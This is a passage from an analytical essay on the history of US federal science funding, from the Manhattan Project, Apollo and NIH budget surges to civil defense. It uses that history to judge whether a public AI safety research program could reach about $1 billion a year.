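The federal government's first payment for atomic research was $6,000. In October 1939, after scientists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic weapon, he set up a committee under the director of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, which houses the American AI testing center). On November 1 the committee recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments by Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University, and the money arrived in February 1940.

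Little changed for the next eighteen months. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that private foundations were still the main supporters of the work in 1939 and 1940. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it in 1941. The reviewers told him twice that the work deserved support, but they couldn't promise a bomb in time for the war.

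A British report changed Bush's mind that July. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in about two years. On October 9, Bush took the findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later. According to the Department of Energy, the project had plenty of money by the spring of 1942 but was short of time.

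| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Graphite and uranium oxide |
| December 1941 | $400,000 | Ernest Lawrence's work on separating uranium |
| Mid-1942 | about $85 million | Planned budget for 1943 |
| December 1942 | $500 million | Itemized in the plan that Roosevelt approved |
| Mid-1944 | $100 million a month | All work, mostly plants |
| 1942 to 1945 | $1.89 billion | Total |

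The monthly rate for 1944 comes from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The total comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which also identifies 1944 as the most expensive year. The Congressional Research Service includes 1946 and reaches a total of $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. It gives 1946 as the peak year, which is probably a mistake, since the main plants were finished by then.

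This history supports the rival view, but not in its simplest form. Scientists feared a German bomb from the beginning, and at first that fear was worth $6,000. The large sums came after Bush had a believable plan and the country was at war. The plan came from an ally, although it also reminded the Americans that Germany had been studying uranium since before the war. (Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb.)

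The way the money was approved would also be hard to repeat. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project or visiting its sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about it gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check". In securitization terms, the audience was one president and a handful of legislators, who were already paying for a war that cost more than a hundred times as much as the project.

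Very little of the money went to research as most people imagine it. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent paid for the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received 4 percent. The laboratory without the plants would have cost about $74 million, which was a large sum in the 1940s, but nobody would cite it today as the model of a giant science program.

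### Sputnik and the politics of alarm

President Eisenhower was not worried when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit on October 4, 1957. Reconnaissance had already shown him that the Soviets were developing rockets powerful enough to do it, and his own government planned to launch a satellite the following spring. He told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and he didn't cut short his golf holiday. He wanted programs that the country could support for decades, and he distrusted hasty efforts driven by fear.

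The public's reaction is less clear. Wolfensberger describes panic, and Eisenhower's science adviser remembered a crisis of confidence. But Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, said in Popular Science's *NASA almost never came to be* that opinion research from the first few days shows people were more excited than scared. In his view, fear came after politicians had made the satellite an issue. The opinion research is better evidence for those first days, since later events often shape people's memories. Even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* ran only a short front-page item at first, then devoted the whole page to Sputnik a day later, after its editors had seen the reaction in the American press.

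Democrats had good reasons to raise the alarm. They were divided over racial integration, and Republicans had been attacking them for years as soft on communism. Charles Brewton, a Democratic congressional aide, thought Sputnik could hurt the Republicans, bring technological progress and make Lyndon Johnson president. Johnson, who led the Senate's Democratic majority, opened hearings in November 1957 on why American missile and space programs were so slow. He warned that whoever controlled space could cause droughts and floods and change the tides.

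Events helped him. In November the Soviets launched a second satellite with a dog on board, and in December the first American attempt blew up on the launch pad in front of the press. Eisenhower's approval rating fell to 49 percent, from 79 percent a year earlier. Congressional committees began to compete for control of the subject, much as Baumgartner and Jones's theory would predict. Some senators wanted to put the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of space, while others wanted a new department of science. Representative Kenneth Keating complained that chairmen might soon be fighting over who got to consider a bill first.

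Eisenhower gave way within months. His administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which at first took over the military's space programs. He wanted to keep all space work in the Defense Department, but his science adviser and Vice President Nixon persuaded him to accept a civilian agency. Congress passed the bill creating NASA in July 1958. Launius doubts the country would have had a separate civilian agency so soon without pressure from Johnson and his allies. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science teaching and student loans.

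The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for research at universities, received the clearest windfall. Blevins (2025), in *NSF and postwar US science*, reports that Congress gave it $225,000 for its first year, fiscal 1951. By fiscal 1958 it had about $50 million, and in response to Sputnik, Congress nearly tripled that to $132.9 million for fiscal 1959. Almost half of that, $62 million, was for education. NSF had been running summer courses for science teachers since 1954, so Congress had a working program it could enlarge at once. NSF also helped the White House design the education plan.

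A rival's success led to a budget increase because an opposition party could use it to accuse the president of doing too little. Sputnik also frightened people because a rocket that could lift a satellite could probably carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. But the sums were modest by later standards. Under Eisenhower, NASA received $964 million for fiscal 1961, and its larger rockets had no agreed destination.

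### Apollo's rise and early decline

John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans in the 1960 campaign over space and over a "missile gap" that later proved not to exist. In office he was more cautious, and the cost of a moon landing worried him. He used his inaugural address to invite the Soviets to explore the stars together. When NASA's administrator asked for a 30 percent budget increase, Kennedy approved more money for large rockets and put off a decision on the rest.

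On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The House space committee met in emergency session the next day, and many members called for a crash program. Less than a week later, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. Their quick defeat humiliated the new administration. On April 20 Kennedy asked Johnson, now vice president, to find out where the United States could still win. Johnson replied that a moon landing was far enough off that the United States could get there first.

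Kennedy put the proposal to Congress on May 25. He presented it as part of a worldwide battle between freedom and tyranny, estimated the cost at $7 billion to $9 billion over five years, and said it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway. Congress agreed almost unanimously. The historian Michael Beschloss, whom Wolfensberger quotes, thinks Kennedy might never have asked for such a program without Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs.

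NASA's appropriation nearly doubled to $1.8 billion for fiscal 1962, doubled again to $3.7 billion for 1963, and peaked at $5.25 billion in 1965. The Congressional Research Service, which uses a narrower measure, puts the peak at $4.5 billion in 1966, when Apollo alone received $3.0 billion. On either measure, NASA's funding grew far faster after 1961 than after Sputnik.

The public was never as keen on the moon program as Congress was. In May 1961 a Gallup poll asked whether the country should spend $40 billion, then a common estimate, to send a man to the moon. Fifty-eight percent said no and 33 percent said yes. Polls during the rest of the decade usually found that about half of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Eisenhower called the moon decision "almost hysterical", and some Republicans called the program a "moon-doggle".

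These polls are a problem for the argument in *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) that domestic enthusiasm mattered at least as much as the Cold War. The paper compares Apollo to a financial bubble. A small group of advocates started the program, and then excitement fed on itself until people accepted costs and dangers that a normal calculation would have ruled out. That may well describe the engineers and politicians involved, but it fits the public less well, except around the time of the landing.

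Gisler and Sornette raise an objection to the rival view. Apollo ended long before the Cold War did, so rivalry alone cannot have sustained its funding. Kennedy himself seems to have had doubts. He suggested a joint moon mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961 and proposed one publicly at the United Nations in September 1963. After learning in 1962 that the Soviets did not plan to race to the moon, he asked Johnson how else they could justify the program. Johnson answered that the future of society was at stake.

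NASA's budget had fallen to $3.99 billion by fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first moon landing. That was 24 percent below its peak, without adjusting for inflation. The budget fell partly because NASA had finished building most of the rockets and launch facilities, and partly because Congress wanted savings during the Vietnam War. Congress made further cuts after the landing, and NASA canceled three planned moon missions. Fear of losing the space race had brought in the money, and by the late 1960s most Americans could see that they were winning.

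### Large sums without a race

The energy crises of the 1970s are harder to square with the view that only a rival brings large sums. After Arab oil producers cut off supplies in 1973, Congress put far more money into energy research. Between 1975 and 1980 this research cost an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average over its fourteen years. President Carter compared the effort to war, but the United States was not racing anyone to invent a new source of energy.

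Supporters of the rival view can reply that oil exporters were a kind of rival, and that the energy program peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the figure for Apollo. It also shrank through the 1980s as oil prices fell. The Congressional Research Service adds that energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap fuel and a cleaner environment, and that private companies would have to buy the results. The bomb and moon programs each had a single goal, and the government was the customer.

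AI safety looks more like energy on both counts, since its goals are hard to define and private companies would have to use most of what a public program discovered. Yet the energy program received several times the $1 billion a year considered here. A program of that size could be less than a hundredth of Apollo's peak as a share of GDP and still count as large. The view that only a rival brings large sums may be right about the very biggest programs without applying to one of this size.

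### Factories and research in the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, allows a closer comparison because its supporters used the same rival to justify two kinds of spending. In both parties, they argued that the United States had to compete with China in computer chips and in science generally.

The act itself appropriated $52.7 billion for chips over five years, including $39 billion to help companies build and equip factories in the United States and about $13 billion for chip research by the Commerce and Defense departments. It also created a tax credit for chip factories. Congress designated the appropriations as emergency spending.

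The science half of the law mostly authorized spending that Congress would have to appropriate later. It authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, enough to double the agency's budget.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated for NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion |

Over these three years, Congress provided less than two-thirds of what it had authorized. NSF's 2024 budget was only slightly above the $8.8 billion it received in 2022, before the act passed, and was lower after inflation. One reason is that a 2023 agreement to raise the government's borrowing limit also capped regular spending for the next two years. The emergency money for chips was exempt from the caps, but NSF had to compete with every other civilian agency for the capped money.

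If rivalry with China were enough to fund research, both halves of the law should have been well funded. The factories had other advantages. A chip shortage had stopped production at car plants in 2021, manufacturers lobbied hard for the subsidies, and states such as Arizona and Ohio expected thousands of jobs. The rivalry probably helped the law to pass, but the money went to the part that also had an industry that wanted it and a shortage that voters had noticed. Chip research got its money too because it was in the same package as the factories. An AI safety program in a similar law would need its funding in the appropriated part.

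### Calls for a Manhattan or Apollo project for AI

The clearest attempt to apply the rival view to AI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations between the two countries. The first of the 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress should fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task.

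The commission recommended long-term federal contracts, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, but did not say how much the program should cost. Most of the money would therefore go to computers and the firms that run them, much as most of the original Manhattan Project's money went to plants. The report said little about safety. In a forum discussion, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one reader searched the report for "alignment" and found no use of the word in the AI sense.

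The idea had a political audience. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which draws on interviews with two of the commissioners, describes a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI companies. A proposal that asks Congress to spend money without regulating the companies might fit that mood well, but the same legislators could see a proposal for safety testing as a way to slow down the American side.

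In the Lawfare article *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer. They think a secret, military-led program would concentrate power and make people distrust AI, as the bomb made people distrust nuclear energy. They also think the United States might lose a contest to build the most power plants and data centers, since China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They expect an open, civilian program to spread the use of AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses.

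Chessen and Martell's plan includes heavy investment in safety and security research. They argue that models will become so expensive that the country must protect them from theft, and that a serious accident would turn people against the technology. This is probably the most promising version of the rival view for AI safety, because it makes safety something a country needs to win. Still, safety is only one of the plan's seven parts, and some of the others, especially new energy supplies, would cost far more. Chessen and Martell estimate that the historical programs cost the equivalent of $100 billion a year. That is closer to the programs' peak annual spending than to their average, but 1 percent of it would be enough for a large safety program.

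Chessen and Martell's choice of Apollo as the peaceful alternative is a little odd. NASA was open and civilian, as they say, but Kennedy asked for the money to beat the Soviet Union. They likewise start from the need for American leadership over China, while hoping to avoid a militarized race. Apollo suggests that a civilian program can get funding because of a rivalry, but it gives little reason to expect the money to last once the country believes it is ahead.

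### Why DeepSeek was not another Sputnik

Two months after the commission's report, China appeared to catch up. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American systems, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

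Washington did not respond as it had in 1958. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* contrasts the tripling of NSF's budget after Sputnik with the Trump administration's 2025 proposals to cut NSF by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares what Congress did in the 1950s with what a president requested, and Congress later rejected most of the cuts. But rejecting cuts is still far from tripling a budget. The post raises the question of why the two responses differed but does not answer it.

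Private money is probably the biggest part of the answer. In 1957 no company was going to build a moon rocket with its own money, so the government had to pay if it wanted to catch up. Marginal Revolution points out that by 2025 the largest technology companies were spending over $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the entire federal government. The day after DeepSeek's release, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. Legislators who feared that China was catching up could reasonably conclude that companies were already responding.

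Party politics also differed. Johnson could blame Sputnik on a president who had been in office for almost five years. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's second inauguration, so Democrats could hardly blame him for it. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and his administration's remedy was faster construction and lighter regulation. No prominent Democrat built a campaign for federal research money around R1, as Johnson had around Sputnik.

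R1 was also less frightening than Sputnik. Americans could see or hear Sputnik pass over their homes, and they knew that a rocket could also carry a nuclear warhead. Millions of them downloaded DeepSeek's free app. It threatened American companies' profits more obviously than anybody's life, and a cheaper model was in some ways good news for its users.

Taylor's theory offers another explanation. The administration was in open conflict with universities, which would have received much of any new research money. If domestic quarrels outweighed the fear of China, his theory would predict what happened, which is that the country saw the threat but declined to fund the people best placed to respond to it. This is plausible, but it's easy to claim in hindsight that one pressure was stronger than the other, and Taylor's measures can't show which was stronger in a single year.

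The episode counts against the shock view as well as the rival view. Congress did not fund the commission's proposal, even though a sudden event had made headlines, the rival was the one Congress worried about most, and the proposal was ready. The administration started the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that program was meant to apply AI to scientific research, not to make AI safe.

Within two years of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and nearly tripled NSF's budget. Almost two years after R1, the American center that tests AI models, including DeepSeek's, still has $10 million a year. A delayed response remains possible, since Kennedy's speech came three and a half years after Sputnik.

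## The view that steady growth beats a sudden jump

Advocates of AI safety who wait for a shock or a rival may wait a long time, as the response to DeepSeek suggests. Some researchers who study science budgets think agencies do better by building a coalition and winning a modest increase every year. Each year's budget becomes the starting point for the next, and the program can hire and train people at a manageable pace. It also gains supporters as it grows, since every laboratory it funds has a reason to defend the budget.

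### How medical research grew

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the best American example. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, its budget was $3.4 million in 1946, $81.1 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965. In 2025 dollars, that is about $56 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. NIH started with less than Britain's AISI has now and took nine years to reach the size of a large AI safety program.

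Much of the credit belongs to Mary Lasker, a wealthy philanthropist, and her ally Florence Mahoney. The National Library of Medicine's *Mary Lasker and the Growth of the National Institutes of Health* describes the yearly routine they developed with Representative John Fogarty and Senator Lister Hill, who chaired the subcommittees that funded NIH. Fogarty scolded officials for requesting too little, then called on eminent doctors whom Lasker had recruited and who knew that Congress expected them to ask for large increases. Fogarty proposed more than the president had requested, and Hill added to that.

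Congress also named institutes after diseases that voters feared. Sampat repeats a story about a congressman who asked, "Whoever died of microbiology?" In 1955 Congress renamed the microbiology institute after allergy and infectious diseases.

The coalition supporting NIH grew with its budget. Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, explains that NIH paid for individual projects, so any university could compete for the money. Universities hired scientists and built laboratories to do so, and then had an investment to protect. Their support probably helped when Congress rejected most of the cuts to science proposed for fiscal 2026.

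But NIH's early growth was not very steady. Laird reports that the budget rose from less than $3 million in 1945 to more than $52 million in 1950, helped by research contracts that NIH took over from the wartime government. From 1950 to 1955 it grew by only about 9 percent a year. The coalition also depended on a few people. Fogarty died in 1967 and Hill retired in 1968, and the next year Congress cut the budget by $20 million.

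### Forty years of research budgets

In *The politics of federal R&D* (2015), Valdivia and Clark measured the kurtosis of yearly changes in research and development budgets across the US government from 1976 to 2015, both by type of research and by agency. They concluded that gradual growth explains far more of the long-term rise than leaps do, and advised agencies to stop asking Congress to double their budgets.

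Total spending grew by an average of 5.1 percent a year. Valdivia and Clark put inflation at 2.4 percent, which seems low, since consumer prices rose by about 3.7 percent a year over the period. Spending grew faster than inflation by either figure.

The kurtosis was 3.68 for the total, 3.39 for applied research, 3.47 for development and 8.28 for basic research. Only the figure for basic research was significantly different from 3, the value for a bell curve. Valdivia and Clark read high kurtosis as stability, with most changes close to the average and "thin tails", meaning few extreme years, while Baumgartner, Jones and other scholars of punctuated equilibrium read it as long calm periods with rare large jumps.

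Both readings imply many small changes, but Valdivia and Clark are wrong about the extremes. The highest kurtosis they found for a single department was 24.45, for research at Veterans Affairs. Their reading implies that this budget should have been the steadiest, but a kurtosis that high requires at least one change almost five standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, a change that large would occur about once in a million years.

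Correcting this reverses some of their findings. Basic research was not especially safe from jumps. Valdivia and Clark also attributed most of the volatility in the total to defense and medical research because the kurtosis of each was below 3 (2.71 for defense and 2.15 for the health department). A low kurtosis shows only that no single year stood out. The NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 through five similar consecutive increases, which could easily leave kurtosis low.

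The interpretation of kurtosis does not affect the long upward trend or the finding that an agency's research budget usually follows its total budget. Changes in total research spending look roughly like a bell curve under either interpretation, although forty years is a small sample. Valdivia and Clark's most important claim for advocates is that budgets return to their old trend after a leap. This claim doesn't depend on kurtosis either, because it comes from following budgets over time, but their main examples are Apollo, whose funding fell before the first moon landing, and the NIH doubling.

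### Keeping quiet or making a public case

Valdivia and Clark describe two ways agencies protect research money. Agencies for which research is a small part of a large budget keep it inconspicuous. The Defense Department spends about an eighth of its budget on research, spread across the armed forces, and when Congress pays for a new military mission, the research budget rises too. Agencies that mainly do research, such as NIH, cannot hide it, so they present it as serving a high public purpose.

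AI safety can go unnoticed at its present size because CAISI receives less than 1 percent of NIST's main research account. A program of $1 billion a year would be too large to go unnoticed there. The Defense Department could absorb it more easily because it spends well over $100 billion a year on research and development. But defense officials would probably favor work on military systems, and a little-known program would have few defenders.

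Advocates of a civilian program this size would need to justify it to the public, which is harder for AI safety than for medicine. Nearly every legislator has a friend or relative with a serious illness, while the worst harms that AI safety researchers worry about have not happened. Advocates might win more support by emphasizing more familiar dangers, such as fraud or attacks on hospital computers, but Congress could then reasonably expect the money to go to those problems rather than to controlling more capable future systems.

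### The War on Cancer

By the late 1960s, Lasker thought steady growth was too slow. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, she wanted an all-out campaign against cancer under a new agency that would report directly to the president, as NASA did. In December 1969, five months after the first moon landing, a committee she had founded bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* reports that she also advertised in important congressional districts, and that startled House members received calls and telegrams from voters.

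Congress then moved quickly, according to the chronology in the Cancer History Project's *Cancer Crusade* (2021). The Senate authorized a panel of experts in April 1970, and the panel reported that December. In January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research, and three days later Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced their own bill. Lasker feared that the bill would die in committee, so she telephoned Ann Landers, whose newspaper advice column was read across the country. In an interview for Columbia University, Lasker recalled that the column brought one senator 60,000 letters and another, who was not even on the committee, 28,000.

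Nixon's rival on cancer research was domestic, not foreign. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler told KFF Health News that Nixon took up the cause partly to deny it to Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election. Scientists objected to a separate agency, and the law Nixon signed in December 1971 was a compromise that kept the National Cancer Institute within NIH but had it send its budget requests directly to the White House.

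The act authorized $1.59 billion over three years. Congress then appropriated about $1.4 billion for fiscal 1972 to 1974, a much larger share of the authorized amount than NSF received after the CHIPS and Science Act. NIH records also list the budget of the heart institute, which Lasker also lobbied for.

| Fiscal year | National Cancer Institute | Heart institute |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $181 million | $161 million |
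| 1972 | $379 million | $233 million |
| 1975 | $692 million | $325 million |
| 1980 | $1,000 million | $527 million |
| 1983 | $988 million | $624 million |

The cancer budget nearly quadrupled in five years. It lagged inflation slightly in the late 1970s and by much more in the early 1980s, while the heart institute regained some of the ground it had lost. But in 1983, the cancer institute's budget was still more than twice its 1970 level after inflation.

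It also disappointed the many people who expected a cure by 1976. When death rates kept rising, critics called the campaign "a medical Vietnam". Sol Spiegelman, who directed a cancer research institute at Columbia, had warned that the attempt was like going to the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The death rate did not peak until 1991, after which it fell by about a third. In the National Library of Medicine's view, the promise of a quick victory reduced Lasker's influence. Advocates who promise to solve AI alignment by a certain date would run the same risk.

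### Doubling the NIH budget

The next surge in medical research funding began as a defense against cuts. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, the House Budget Committee told John Porter, whose subcommittee funded NIH, to cut the agency's budget by 5 percent a year for five years. *John Porter*, an article in The Scientist, recounts that he brought Nobel laureates and the heads of drug companies to see House Speaker Newt Gingrich. In Porter's account for NFID (2023), an infectious disease foundation, Gingrich listened for about an hour and admitted a mistake. Porter then gave NIH a 5.2 percent increase while cutting or freezing almost everything else in his bill. He moved the increase into separate legislation so that other members could not take money from it.

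Research!America, a lobbying group, wanted to double the NIH budget in five years, which required increases of about 15 percent a year, according to The Scientist's *Research Funds Bonanza Going Up In Smoke*. President Clinton requested an 8.4 percent increase for fiscal 1999, and some of that depended on a tobacco tax that the Senate had blocked. Congress provided about 15 percent anyway. In *Following Science Policy*, Smaglik describes a soaring economy and an unprecedented budget surplus at the time, which made the increase easier to approve.

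Porter led the effort in the House, and Voronoi, a data website, credits Senators Arlen Specter, a Republican, and Tom Harkin, a Democrat, with championing it. Sampat (2024) writes in *Doubling Down* that universities and patient groups supported them and that advocates placed poll-tested messages in newspapers around the country. The advocates argued that research would reduce the cost of disease and make American industry more competitive, but no rival country motivated the effort as the Soviet Union had motivated Apollo.

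Accounts differ on who chose the pace of the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, write that Congress wanted to take ten years and the Clinton administration chose five. Iglehart and Smith (2000), in *Medical Research Funding*, report that legislators wanted five years and Clinton preferred closer to ten. The second account is probably right, because it fits Clinton's smaller request and was written midway through the doubling.

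NSF's supporters tried to copy the campaign. According to Physics Today's *NSF Budget Doubling Stalls, but Increases Likely* (2002), a last-minute procedural move stopped a Senate bill to double the agency's budget in five years. NSF had support in both parties, but no patients to write letters on its behalf.

These surges show that lobbying can win a large increase without a disaster or a foreign enemy. However, the programs were already big. In 2025 dollars, the cancer institute had about $1.5 billion in 1970 and NIH had about $27 billion in 1998. If CAISSI's budget grew by the same proportion as the cancer institute's did between 1970 and 1975, it would be less than $40 million a year.

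### What happened when the growth stopped

The last installment brought NIH's budget to $27.2 billion in fiscal 2003. The budget then grew only 3 percent in 2004, about 2 percent in 2005, and not at all in 2006 or 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen calculate that, because the cost of biomedical research kept rising, NIH could buy 10.9 percent less in 2007 than in 2004. This severely affected scientists who applied for its main research grants.

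| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time applicants: success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Experienced applicants: applications | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Experienced applicants: success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Laird reports that the success rate for NIH research grants fell from about a third in the late 1990s to just under a fifth in the 2010s, although Congress had doubled the agency's budget partly to reduce competition for grants. The rate fell because NIH awarded fewer grants while scientists sent in more applications. The doubling had brought more researchers into the field, and scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied several times.

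Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a simple model of the number of working scientists:

Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year. It needs 50 newly trained recruits a year to stay the same size. If it doubles in five years by growing by 200 scientists a year, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once growth stops, it needs only 100 a year, so openings fall by almost two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget. If the field takes twenty years to double, openings fall by only about a third when growth stops.

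Fast growth is also more disruptive. Setting up five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If each year's disruption rises with the square of the number of scientists added that year, doubling the field in five years causes four times as much total disruption as doubling it in twenty.

This hurt young scientists most. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs (recent PhDs in temporary research jobs), while the number of senior scientists who ran laboratories barely changed. When growth stopped, there were too few permanent jobs for the postdocs. The average age of scientists winning their first main NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute that rise to a longer trend, which the doubling did not reverse.

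They also found little sign that the doubling had sped up science. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the rate of growth did not rise. They admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, or whether the papers got better.

The case against the surge is weaker if we count all the money it brought. NIH's budget had been growing by 6 to 7 percent a year before the doubling. At 6.5 percent growth, NIH would have received about $146 billion between 1999 and 2006. *GOP Delivers on Promise*, a chart that celebrates the doubling, shows that it received about $189 billion. But by 2016 NIH's budget was $32.3 billion, according to its *History of Congressional Appropriations, Fiscal Years 2000 to 2019*, about $10 billion less than 6.5 percent growth would have produced. This supports Valdivia and Clark's view that the gains from leaps in funding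 fade, although Congress might not have kept up such growth for eighteen years. Much of the damage also came from the freeze, which Congress could have avoided by slowing the increases gradually.

### How fast AI safety could spend new money well

Economists call the amount a field can spend well its absorptive capacity. Plans and grants from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of the gap between AI safety's current scale and a program of $1 billion a year. At the cost per person of FAS's proposed center, that budget would pay for about 1,000 technical staff. The Alignment Project's first grants averaged about £450,000, or $600,000. A fund with $1 billion a year would need about 1,700 projects of that size annually, compared with just over 60 in that first round.

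Those numbers do not prove that the field lacks good researchers. The number of strong applicants the Alignment Project rejected would be a better guide to spare capacity than the number it funded. But governments would compete with AI companies for many of the same people. Freeman and Van Reenen warn that if the supply of scientists cannot grow quickly, new money at first raises salaries rather than producing more research.

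AI safety has some advantages over medicine. Experienced computer scientists and mathematicians can switch to it without starting a new doctorate, and the Alignment Project already recruits from other disciplines. A program can also spend money on computing faster than it can train people. Where AI systems can do safety research, computing can replace some of the scarce staff, though people would still have to check the results.

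A sensible first increase would therefore pay for secure computers, testing staff and multi-year grants to established researchers in neighboring fields, and leave most new training programs for later. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little money to each grant, which universities would save to keep researchers employed when budgets level off.

### The objection from speed

AI may be changing too fast for gradual growth. The table below shows how many years a budget would take to reach $1 billion at different growth rates, starting from either CAISI's current $10 million or the $84 million that IFP recommends, which is close to AISI's current budget.

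| Yearly growth | From $10 million | From $84 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (average for federal research, 1976–2015) | 94 years | 51 years |
| 15% (the NIH doubling) | 33 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 6 years |
| 100% | 7 years | 4 years |

If its budget grew at the average rate for federal research, CAISSI would reach $1 billion in about 2120. Even at the pace of the NIH doubling, which was fast enough to disrupt a whole field, it would have only $20 million after five years. Modest yearly increases can sustain a large program, but they cannot make one this small grow large soon enough to matter to anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a decade.

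In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen write that sharp increases are sometimes preferable, though they do not say when. Their model favors slow growth partly because it includes the cost of expanding quickly but not the harm from delay. Some wasted grants and inflated salaries would be worth accepting if the research arrived in time to prevent a catastrophe.

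The argument for a sudden jump depends on the money producing useful research quickly, and on a deadline that nobody knows. If the danger is further away than assumed, a surge followed by a freeze could drive out the young researchers whom the field will need later. The risk is greater for a program justified by urgency, because Congress may lose interest if the danger does not arrive when predicted.

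Advocates have options between a single jump and growth of 5 percent a year. NIH's budget grew by an average of 42 percent a year between 1946 and 1955, before adjusting for inflation, with most of the increase in the first few years. NIH had wartime contracts to build on, and Lasker's witnesses returned to Congress every year to ask for more. A similar path for AI safety would begin with a jump to about $100 million, which existing plans already itemize, followed by several years of very fast growth.

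## Does protection get funded without an enemy? Evidence from past programs

A large public AI safety program would be a protective program, like civil defense or the search for dangerous asteroids, and its benefit would be the harm it prevented.

Five American protective programs resemble AI safety more than the moon landing does. Civil defense and biodefense guarded against a human enemy, while pandemic preparedness, asteroid detection and climate research had no such enemy. If a program needs a rival to get large sums, the last three should have stayed small.

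### Fallout shelters

The federal government set up a civil defense agency during the Korean War, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. Blanchard (1986) recounts in *American Civil Defense 1945* that the agency first asked Congress for $403 million and received $31.75 million. By the time the request arrived in March 1951, the war had begun to stabilize and fear in Washington had eased.

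The agency also argued its case badly. It wanted $250 million for shelters, and when the House Appropriations Committee asked how it had arrived at such a round number, an official replied that it seemed a good first start. Nobody could tell the committee what the money would buy or how many lives it would save. The director had also guessed offhand that a complete system would cost $300 billion. Opponents treated this as the price of a merely adequate system and argued that a few million dollars would be wasted. The agency asked for $250 million again in each of the next two years, without success. Supporters of a billion-dollar AI safety program without an itemized budget could expect similar questions.

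The shock of Sputnik and the rivalry with the Soviet Union helped NASA, but civil defense got almost no money for shelters. In November 1957, a month after the launch, a panel of presidential advisers called the Gaither Committee submitted a report recommending $25 billion for fallout shelters, which it thought would prevent nearly half the casualties in a nuclear war. Eisenhower refused, partly because he wanted a balanced budget and partly because he was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union.

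Kennedy argued for shelters on May 25, 1961, in the speech that also proposed going to the moon. He conceded that they could not deter an attack or protect people from a direct hit, but called them insurance against an accidental or irrational war, "insurance which we could never forgive ourselves for foregoing". Two months later, with the Soviet Union threatening to force Western troops out of Berlin, he asked on television for $207.6 million on top of the $104.2 million already planned. Time's *All Out Against Fallout* reports that the country had spent only $619 million on civil defense in the previous ten years. Congress approved the whole $207.6 million, about $2.2 billion in 2025 dollars.

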